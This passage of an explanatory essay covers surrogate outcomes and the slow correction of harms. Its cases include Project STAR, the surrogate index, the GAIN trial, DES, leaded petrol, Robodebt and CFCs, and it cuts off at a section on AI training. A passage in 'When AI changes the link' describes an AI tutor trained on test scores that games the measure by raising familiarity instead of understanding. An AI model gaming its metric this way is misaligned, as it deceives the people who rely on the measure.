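An older Tennessee experiment, Project STAR, assigned 11,571 pupils in 79 schools to small classes of about 15 or regular classes of about 22 between 1985 and 1989. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) linked the pupils to their adult tax records. Small classes had raised test scores by about five percentile points. At age 20, pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college, compared with an average of 26 per cent. Their earnings at 27 did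 not clearly differ from those of other pupils, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain.

Chetty and colleagues also compared classrooms, since chance had put some pupils in classes that did unusually well. These pupils' advantage on tests faded in later grades, but they earned more as adults. Their gains in effort and behaviour had lasted. The kindergarten test was therefore a better guide to adult earnings than a test taken several years later.

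| Study | Participants | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville | 506 boys | No clear effect on crime after 3 and 11 years | Harm after 30 years, no clear difference in deaths after 72 |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten | 2,990 children | Ahead after one year | Behind in sixth grade |
| Boston preschool | Over 4,000 children | No detectable effect on state tests | More college attendance |
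| Project STAR | 11,571 pupils | Higher test scores, which then faded | More in college at 20, earnings at 27 unclear |

These four cases can't show how often early results mislead, because researchers remember them partly for their surprising late results. There are also very few similar studies. In its application for further funding, reproduced on Grantome, the Tennessee team pointed out that no well-controlled experiment on ordinary public pre-kindergarten had a long follow-up. O-Lab, a research group in Berkeley, describes the Boston study as the first randomised study of the long-term effects of a large preschool programme. In a related field, Welsh, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Early Developmental Crime Prevention*, found 12 high-quality studies to review and concluded that developmental crime prevention programmes bring significant improvements over the life course.

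Even those 12 may not represent crime prevention in general. Following people for decades costs money, which is easier to raise for a programme that looked promising or became famous. It also takes good records and some luck. McCord could find the men in her study partly because she had kept careful files since the 1950s and because 78 per cent of them still lived in Massachusetts.

### When an early measure can stand in for a late outcome

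Doctors have the same difficulty with slow diseases, and often judge a treatment by something they can observe sooner, such as the size of a tumour instead of the length of a patient's life. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition that such an early measure should meet. Once someone knows a patient's early measure, learning which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the late outcome. In symbols,

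W ⊥ Y | S, X

where W is the treatment, Y the late outcome, S the early measure and X the patient's characteristics before treatment. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Another way to write the condition is

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

The condition is much stricter than a high correlation between S and Y. Suppose an education ministry randomly assigns 2,000 children to a reading programme or to ordinary lessons, tests them at eight and finds out at thirty who has steady work. The figures are invented:

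| | Ordinary lessons | Reading programme |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed the test at 8 | 500 | 700 |
| In steady work at 30, of those who passed | 400 (80%) | 455 (65%) |
| In steady work at 30, of those who failed | 200 (40%) | 105 (35%) |
| In steady work at 30, all children | 600 | 560 |

The programme raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and in both groups children who pass are far more likely to have steady work later. But the programme reduces the number who get steady work by 40 in a thousand. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A ministry that applied the old employment rates, 80 per cent for children who pass and 40 per cent for those who fail, to the new pass rate would expect 680 children in a thousand to have steady work, a gain of 80. Prentice's condition fails here because a child who passed has an 80 per cent chance of steady work after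 ordinary lessons but a 65 per cent chance after the programme.

Several things could produce such numbers. The programme might take time away from something the test doesn't cover, such as learning to get on with other children, and so harm their chances of finding work. Or passing might predict work mainly because attentive parents help with both. Raising a child's score doesn't make the parents more attentive, so the expected gain in employment would not appear, though this alone would not make anyone worse off. A programme can also help some children and set back others. If those it helps would have found work anyway and those it sets back needed the skill, the average score can rise while employment falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar danger for online services, where a change can raise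 short-term engagement but reduce the number of users who stay, because of hidden differences between users.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two drugs improved an early measure but increased deaths. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting them to save lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

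The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, which was the early measure, but more than doubled the death rate. They could also set off dangerous heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats doesn't capture. The harm showed within a year once researchers compared deaths in two comparable groups. Doctors had gone without that evidence because the early measure seemed good enough.

### The surrogate index

One early measure is unlikely to capture everything that a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs a new trial, for which only early measures exist so far, and older records of other people for whom both early measures and late outcomes are known. It has four steps:

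1. In the older records, the researcher fits a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and background characteristics. The older records don't need to show who received any treatment.
2. The researcher applies this formula to each person in the new trial, in both the treatment and the control group.
3. The researcher averages the predictions in each group.
4. The difference between the two averages is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

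If the formula adds up the early measures with fixed weights, the estimate is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that in older records each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading goes with a 0.2 percentage point higher chance. In a trial, smaller classes raise mathematics scores by five points and reading scores by three. The estimated effect on finishing school is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

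The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The treatment and control groups must be similar, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. The link between the early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the older records as in the new trial. Athey and colleagues call this third assumption comparability, and note that earlier work on early measures had relied on it without stating it.

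Using several measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict sales. If its older records come from informative advertisements, clicks and sales go together. A misleading advertisement can then attract many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the advertiser would predict too many sales. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reveal part of the error, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave. Similarly, it is harder to do well on several different tests by drilling than on one.

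A researcher can't check the three assumptions from early results alone. They have to wait for the late outcomes or use an old trial in which those outcomes are already known.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues used a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 served as controls. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average earnings by $249 a quarter.

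The team then set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them. For the older records they used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, leaving out who had been in the programme. They compared the index with a simple alternative that assumes the average effect seen so far will last.

| Quarters of results used | Effect on employment if the average so far lasts | Effect on employment from the surrogate index |
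|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The simple method overshoots because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which had a large early effect that shrank over time. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years early. Its earnings estimate of $239 a quarter was also close.

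The task was easier than it sounds, because the outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, including the six already observed. Those six account for about two of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the published figures imply a predicted effect of about 5.0 points and a true effect of about 5.3, so the prediction was still good. But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the effect over all 36. With three quarters, the index would have missed a third of the effect.

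Athey and colleagues also checked the assumptions against the data. With six quarters of measures, Prentice's condition held well, but comparability did not. People in Riverside had slightly lower employment than people elsewhere with the same early records, and the gap was three times its standard error, though this had little effect on the estimate. They also calculated how widely the true effect on employment could range if they dropped one assumption entirely. It could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without Prentice's condition, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability. So six quarters of results were not enough for the index to establish whether the programme helped or harmed over nine years without assumptions about how people's working lives usually develop.

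For this reason Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have already matched the late results of several trials. If six quarters of employment records were enough to predict the late results of many job-training programmes, using them to evaluate the next programme would be more credible.

### What technology firms have found

Online companies can build such a library much faster, because they run thousands of experiments a year and their "late" outcomes arrive within months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the surrogate index on 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 versions under test ("arms"), using 14 days of data to predict results at 63 days. Conclusions from the index matched those from the 63-day results 95 per cent of the time. When the index supported launching a change, the 63-day results also supported it 79 per cent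 of the time. These figures come from a summary in *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to score the reliability of early measures and find the groups of users for whom they fail.

The second figure is more informative because most changes to a mature product make little difference. If nine in ten had no effect, always predicting "no effect" would be right 90 per cent of the time. The 63-day result would not have supported about one launch in five. The Netflix study still concluded that using the early measure was worthwhile, because shorter tests let the company try more ideas. A team that waits 14 days can run 26 tests one after another in a year, compared with five if it waits 63. As with genomic prediction in cattle, more cycles can make up for some loss of accuracy.

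*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studies discounts for newspaper subscribers over a longer period. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2026 workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. They broadly agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad, or the reverse, between the short and the long run. Microsoft had searched its records in 2012 and found no experiment in which a clear result in one direction became a clear result in the other. Participants thought that published work exaggerates the problem of reversals because they make better stories. The size of an effect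 changes more often. On Pandora, a music service, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double the effect at two months.

The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what users see. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but more after three months. Facebook also found that sending fewer, more relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first, but increased it after a year. In all three cases, the early measure was how much people used the service, and poor content raised it for a while.

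The firms' evidence has its own selection problem. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad, and run long experiments only for changes they consider important. An experiment that looks harmful after a week rarely runs for a year, so firms know less about whether early harm lasts than about whether early gains last.

Chance can also make an early measure look better than it is. Suppose a firm splits its users at random many times and changes nothing. Some groups will by chance include more enthusiasts, who use the service more both this week and in two months. Across these experiments, the early measure will appear to predict the late one very well, although no treatment has had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in two and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The two halves share any real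 effect of the treatment, but not these chance differences.

Specialists worry more about indices fitted to ordinary records, as in the GAIN test, than about those fitted to past experiments. People with more free time use a service more in every period, so this week's usage predicts next year's even if increasing usage this week would have no effect on next year's. On Pandora, researchers compared several methods based on ordinary records with a 21-month experiment, and some got even the direction of the effect wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases where such hidden differences exist. The workshop's participants often preferred to use the early value of the outcome itself, a simpler measure, because they found it hard to beat and managers could understand why it had changed. They also agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment,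 even if a firm can run only a few.

These tests cover weeks, months or, for GAIN, nine years. They give good reason to use early measures for familiar kinds of change over such periods, but much less reason to trust a test score at age eight to predict outcomes at age thirty.

### When AI changes the link

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that Prentice's condition and comparability both require the relationship between early and late outcomes to stay the same. Prentice's condition requires this across treated and untreated people, and comparability requires it across the older data and the new trial. A new technology can make the relationship differ in either comparison.

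Suppose that in older school records, each extra ten marks for essays went with an increase of three percentage points in the chance of steady work at thirty, because pupils who wrote good essays had practised organising their thoughts. A writing assistant then raises marks by 20. The index predicts a gain of six points, but if the assistant did the organising, the pupils may gain nothing or even lose practice they would otherwise have had. A supervised exam without the assistant would be a better early measure. But AI may also change which skills employers pay for by the time the pupils are thirty, in which case even an accurate measure of skill would lead to a wrong prediction.

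The risk grows when developers train an AI system to raise the early measure. Sigerson and colleagues describe a small version of this, which a workshop participant called "metric gaming". A firm learns from past experiments that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. It then sends every user a notification on day 7. Activity that day rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity on day 60, because users are responding to the reminder.

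A strong past correlation between an early measure and a late outcome gives little assurance that the measure will stay reliable once a system is trained to raise it. Suppose that a programme's effect on test scores has two independent parts, lasting understanding and familiarity with the style of the test. Across past programmes, the standard deviation was three points for understanding and one point for familiarity. The effect on scores then has a correlation of 0.95 with the effect on understanding, and an index fitted to those programmes would attribute 90 per cent of any gain to understanding. Now developers train a tutoring system to raise scores, and an hour of its teaching can add either one point of understanding or five points of familiarity. Training will favour familiarity because it raises scores more per hour. If the system raises scores by 20 points, the index will attribute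 18 of them to understanding, when the true figure may be close to zero.

This problem did not appear in the past programmes because their designers had not searched so hard for ways to raise the score. Combining several measures would make the search harder, as it does with misleading advertisements, but only until developers train the system on the combination as well. It is safer to keep at least one good measure out of training and use it only to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Even this protection weakens if developers test many versions and keep whichever does best on the reserved measure.

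A permanent AI tutor also differs from a short course of treatment. Sigerson and colleagues note that a lasting change to a service goes on affecting people after the experiment ends, so measurements taken during the experiment can't capture its full effect. They say similar problems may apply to chatbots. A short trial of an AI tutor might measure a term's gains accurately and still miss the effects of ten more years of daily use.

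The records needed for a new index will take a long time to arrive. To predict life at thirty from measures at ten, a researcher in 2026 has to use people who were ten in 2006 or earlier, and none of them had a chatbot at that age. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the first children who were ten when chatbots were in wide use will turn thirty in about 2043. Researchers can check for problems sooner with an intermediate outcome, as Athey and colleagues also recommend. They could use older records to predict how the ten-year-olds of 2023 will be doing at fifteen, then compare the prediction with what they find in 2028. A large error would show that the old link had already broken, 15 years before the final results. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence that the link still holds, since the link between fifteen and thirty could still change.

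## How long it took to correct slow harms

Most products go on sale before anyone has long-term results for them, and people keep adopting them while the evidence comes in. Suppose 4 million children a year, roughly one year's births in the United States, start using a product that causes damage which takes 15 years to show. By the time doctors recognise the problem, 60 million children will have used the product. Only those who started in the first year will have had time to show the damage, and the other 56 million won't yet know whether they were harmed. Another 4 million children will start using the product for each further year that people argue about the evidence.

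The time it takes to correct a slow harm has four parts:

1. the time until the harm appears
2. the time until somebody recognises its cause
3. the time until the people in charge decide to stop
4. the time until the effects clear

The first part of the time it takes to correct a slow harm is the feedback delay. New users keep arriving during the first three parts, while the fourth part depends on how long the damage lasts.

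### A drug for pregnant women

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen that American doctors prescribed from 1940 to prevent miscarriage. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed to it, counting the women who took it and their children.

In the late 1960s doctors in Boston began to see a rare cancer of the vagina, clear cell adenocarcinoma, in teenagers and young women. One patient's mother wondered whether DES, a drug she had taken in pregnancy, was the cause. Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared eight patients with 32 other young women and found that seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES and none of the other women's mothers had. They published this in April 1971, and later that year the Food and Drug Administration told doctors to stop prescribing the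 drug to pregnant women. European doctors continued until 1978. According to the *DES Timeline* by the campaign group DES Action, some American doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women into the early 1980s.

The cancers took years to appear, but evidence against prescribing DES was available 18 years before they were linked to the drug. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago reported that DES did not prevent miscarriage in a trial where about 800 pregnant women took it and about 800 took a placebo. Prescriptions declined after this and other studies, but they didn't stop. Doctors could have given up the drug in the 1950s without knowing anything about cancer, because it had no benefit to justify an unknown risk.

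Doctors noticed the cancer largely because it was so unusual. The daughters of women who took DES have about 40 times the normal risk, yet only about one in 1,000 develops it. If DES had instead added one case per thousand to breast cancer, which about one American woman in eight gets, the rate would have risen from 125 to 126 per thousand, and probably nobody would have noticed. Some other harms were far more common. According to the National Cancer Institute, the risk of a premature delivery by age 45 is 53 per cent for these daughters and 18 per cent for other women. The youngest daughters are now in their fifties, and researchers are still studying the grandchildren.

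### Lead in petrol

The harm from leaded petrol probably began much sooner after its launch, but it was harder to see. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and American garages began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. At a government conference in 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. A committee then examined 252 men over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might create very different conditions and asked for further study.

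For the next four decades the industry paid for most of that study. Its leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and that lead did no harm below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that a typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. If he was right, Kehoe had mistaken contamination for the natural level, because everyone he could use for comparison had already absorbed lead from some source. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with a lot of lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with little, a difference too small for parents and teachers to see in one child.

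The United States began removing lead from petrol partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to reduce other pollutants, and most did so with these converters, so most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. Separately, in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered gradual cuts in lead on health grounds. Manufacturers sued, and in 1976 a court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm.

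The cuts then produced the evidence for larger ones. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the amount in petrol. In 1985 the agency ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent in the lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as children.

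### Two automated benefit systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people within weeks, but the government took years to stop it. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover overpaid benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, which the system divided evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. The system counts A$1,000 of income in each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she was on benefits. She then owes money unless she can prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years ago.

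An official inquiry, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and several other sources make it possible to date the correction closely:

- **November 2014.** Government lawyers advise that averaging doesn't accord with the law, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts.
- **March 2015.** The cabinet's spending committee approves a proposal that doesn't mention averaging.
- **September 2016.** After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department starts sending 20,000 notices a week.
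- **January 2017.** The press is full of false debts, and the department pauses the system.
- **April 2017.** The Ombudsman reports that the system follows the law, and it resumes.
- **2017 onwards.** Tribunal members rule that averages alone can't prove a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes how the department neither appealed nor followed these rulings, which kept them out of public view.
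- **August 2018.** Outside solicitors conclude in a draft that the method is unlawful. Nobody acts on it.
- **September 2019.** The Solicitor-General reaches the same conclusion after two people challenge their debts in court.
- **November 2019.** The minister announces that averages alone will no longer create debts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and that another had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015.

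By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts against 99,404 people. The government later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, so most of them probably received their debts after the problem was public. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Officials had expected gross savings of about A$1.1 billion, but the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 claimants will share another A$475 million and are expected to receive it before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

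The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal lasted much longer. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and made them repay all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of very small mistakes. From 2013 it also used a self-learning program to choose which claims to check, and for some time one factor was whether the applicant was Dutch. The harsh repayment rule was older than the program, so the program doesn't account for all the harm.

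Each family saw its own debt at once, but the pattern took years to emerge. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo advising it to compensate one group of parents. The National Ombudsman recommended the same that August. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and in October 2019 the highest administrative court dropped its strict reading of the repayment rule. Until then, officials could say that the courts agreed with them. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* says this inquiry showed what had happened but not how it could have happened. A second inquiry explained how in 2024.

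Some effects are hard to count. DutchNews put the number of children removed from affected families at over 1,600, but DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) gives 3,104, and neither figure measures how many removals the debts caused. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents as victims, which comes to at least €600 million at the basic payment of €30,000 each.

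### Late outcomes and ignored evidence

The table includes a fifth case, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Several dates are matters of judgement, especially the year a harm appeared and the year someone recognised it.

| Case and start | Until harm appeared | Until recognised | Until decision | Until effects clear | First usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
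| DES, 1940 | About 26 years | 5 years (1971) | Under a year in the US, 7 in Europe | Over 50 years so far | 1953, no benefit |
| Leaded petrol in the US, 1923 | 1 year for workers, probably a few for children | About 40 years (1965) | 8 years to first limits, 31 to a ban | Decades | 1925, doctors' warnings |
| Robodebt, 2015 | Weeks | About 18 months (January 2017) | Nearly 3 years | About 7 years | 2014, legal advice |
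| Dutch childcare benefit, 2004 | About a year | About 12 years (2017) | About 2 years | Over 7 years so far | 2017, internal memo |
| CFCs, about 1930 | About 50 years | 6 years before harm appeared (1974) | 4 years for US aerosols, 13 for a treaty | About 80 years | 1974, chemical theory |

Only DES and CFCs had outcomes that were slow to appear. Robodebt's results came back within weeks, but for its first three years at full scale the department saw them and kept using income averaging, so it didn't complete a single feedback cycle on that method in that time. A rule requiring the department to publish or appeal adverse rulings might have helped, but faster results would not have.

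Hamilton's 1925 warning about leaded petrol was right, but nobody had measured what small doses of lead do to children, so the committee was arguably entitled to say that it lacked proof. The mistake was to leave the follow-up to the companies that sold leaded petrol, which had little reason to look hard for harm.

These histories also contain only harms that somebody eventually noticed. A product launched in 2000 that does damage after 40 years can't appear in them yet, so recent cases will tend to have short lags. Common but slight harms, such as the loss of a few IQ points, may never appear. The histories also leave out fears that came to nothing, so they can't show how often warnings turn out to be right.

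### Acting on theory

Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, which companies sold from the 1930s as safe gases for refrigerators and later for spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air breaks them down. They drift upwards until strong sunlight splits off a chlorine atom, which then takes part in two reactions:

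Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, before anyone had detected a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs. In 1990 they tightened it to a complete phase-out. In a NASA simulation of a world without such controls, published in 2009, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Recovery is slow because one common CFC stays in the air for about 50 years on average and another for about 100. United Nations scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover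 around 2066.

Chemists could rely on understanding instead of trial and error because they could divide a process lasting decades into short steps and test each one separately. They measured the speed of the chlorine reactions in laboratories. James Lovelock had already found that the air contained roughly as much of one CFC as industry had ever released, so nothing was removing it quickly. By 1977, instruments on balloons had detected the predicted chlorine compound high in the atmosphere. Researchers therefore had many quick feedback cycles on the parts of the process, though none on the whole, and these gave them the kind of understanding that Christiano recommends.

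The theory was still wrong about important details. Official estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose and fell during the 1970s and 1980s, and no model predicted the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. The theory also persuaded only some governments. World use of CFCs was growing again by the mid-1980s, and governments agreed to the treaty after the hole was discovered. Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the gases and substitutes were within reach. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well.

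Nobody in 1940 could have set out such a sequence of steps for DES, from a hormone taken in pregnancy to cancer in a daughter 20 years later. Tracing how a child's use of a chatbot affects her life at thirty seems closer to the DES case than to ozone chemistry. Researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether pupils remember less when a chatbot does their homework, but the effects also depend on friendships, schools and a labour market that doesn't exist yet.

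### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described why it is hard to correct a technology's harms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol was one of his cases. By 1970 carmakers had spent decades designing engines for the high-octane fuel that lead made cheap, and refineries would have had to invest heavily to make that fuel without lead. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could detect early and correct cheaply.

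*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait may leave society exposed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that waiting could even make some risks impossible to reduce.

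Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched. Bengio and colleagues point out that poor rules can too, which is a reason to make early rules easy to repeal. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans would have been fairly easy to reverse. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong about CFCs damaging the ozone layer, companies would have lost some money but could have gone back to using them within a few years.

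Market incentives make the wait longer. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, and argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be getting the missing evidence. This partly resolves the dilemma, since a duty to collect data is useful whether or not the product turns out to be harmful. But if the outcome takes 20 years, policymakers still have to decide what to allow in the meantime.

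### Staged roll-outs

A staged roll-out limits the number of people who use a product before the results arrive. If only 1 per cent of the 4 million children in the opening example can use the product for 15 years, it reaches 600,000 of them instead of 60 million. A harmful product then spares 59.4 million children, but with a beneficial one the same 59.4 million go without. If p is the chance that the product is harmful, h the average harm per child and b the average benefit, holding back is worthwhile when

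p × h > (1 − p) × b

With a 10 per cent chance of harm, the harm to each child would have to be more than nine times the benefit.

The benefit lost by waiting can be large. In 1991 a British trial found that folic acid prevented about 72 per cent of repeat cases of spina bifida and similar birth defects. The United States required it in flour and other grain products from 1998. Britain hesitated, partly for fear that it might hide a deficiency of another vitamin or encourage cancer, and its rule takes effect only in December 2026. *Prevention of neural tube defects in the UK* (Morris, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) estimated that following the American policy would have prevented about 2,000 affected pregnancies by 2012.

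AI developers already release some models in stages, but the stages are short. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so its capabilities could be assessed (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve future ones. Ninety days may be long enough to find out whether a model can break into computers, but it is only about one sixtieth of the 15 years in the example, so it can't reveal a harm that slow.

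### Unexposed comparison groups

A comparison group reverses the proportions of a staged roll-out. If 99 per cent of children get the product and 1 per cent don't, only 600,000 miss any benefit over 15 years. When the product is good, far fewer children miss out than in a staged roll-out, but when it is bad, the comparison group protects hardly anyone until the results arrive. It is useful because it shortens the second part of the lag, the time until somebody recognises the cause.

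In the 1970s researchers traced the children of the women in the Chicago DES trial and, using the placebo group for comparison, found abnormalities in those who had been exposed. Premature delivery rates were 53 per cent with exposure and 18 per cent without, a difference that about 100 women in each group would have been enough to detect. The cancer was far too rare to detect reliably this way. If the risk is one in 1,000, there is a 67 per cent chance of seeing no cases among roughly 400 daughters. Detecting such rare harms takes national registers and doctors who notice unusual cases.

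It is also hard to keep a comparison group unexposed. By the time Patterson studied lead, everyone had been exposed. A school can keep chatbots out of its lessons, but its pupils may use them at home, and families who avoid chatbots will differ from others in many ways. Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows chatbot users over long periods, so comparison groups for today's children would have to be set up while some children are still unexposed.

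### Expiry dates and reversible commitments

An expiry date ends permission for a product or programme unless somebody renews it. This shortens the third part of the lag, because the programme stops if officials do nothing. If Robodebt had needed a new vote in 2017, with the legal advice and tribunal rulings under consideration, ministers would have found it harder to continue the scheme.

Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Schools and companies invest less in something that may end in five years, and a good programme can lapse because parliament is busy. Renewal can also become a formality. The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date in 2005, and in 2006 it made most of them permanent. This is more likely when outcomes are slow. If effects take 20 years to appear, a five-year permission comes up for renewal three times before the first result.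 Those renewals are useful only if they depend on an early measure or on proof that somebody is still collecting the data.

A commitment is reversible if people can return to what they did before, which usually means paying for two systems at once. A school that adopts an AI tutor would have to keep enough teachers who can teach without it, and a benefits office would need staff who can check a claim by hand. This spending looks wasteful every year until somebody needs the old system. Some releases can't be reversed. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, whatever people later discover about it.

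Withdrawing a product doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Most American doctors could stop prescribing DES as soon as the warning arrived in 1971, but by then it had reached millions of people. When harm takes 15 years to appear, even a product that is easy to withdraw can affect 60 million children, so the ability to withdraw it works best when only a small group receives it at first.

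## Experiments in training AI on longer tasks

AI developers usually see results far sooner than drug regulators or education ministries do. A model can attempt a puzzle thousands of times in an hour while a program checks every answer. But feedback becomes scarcer as tasks get longer, and researchers have begun to measure how much this slows learning.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The text contains the right answer, so the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model works on tasks such as math problems and programming. It may write thousands of tokens and take many actions before a program checks the result, and often the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded.

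### One verdict per task

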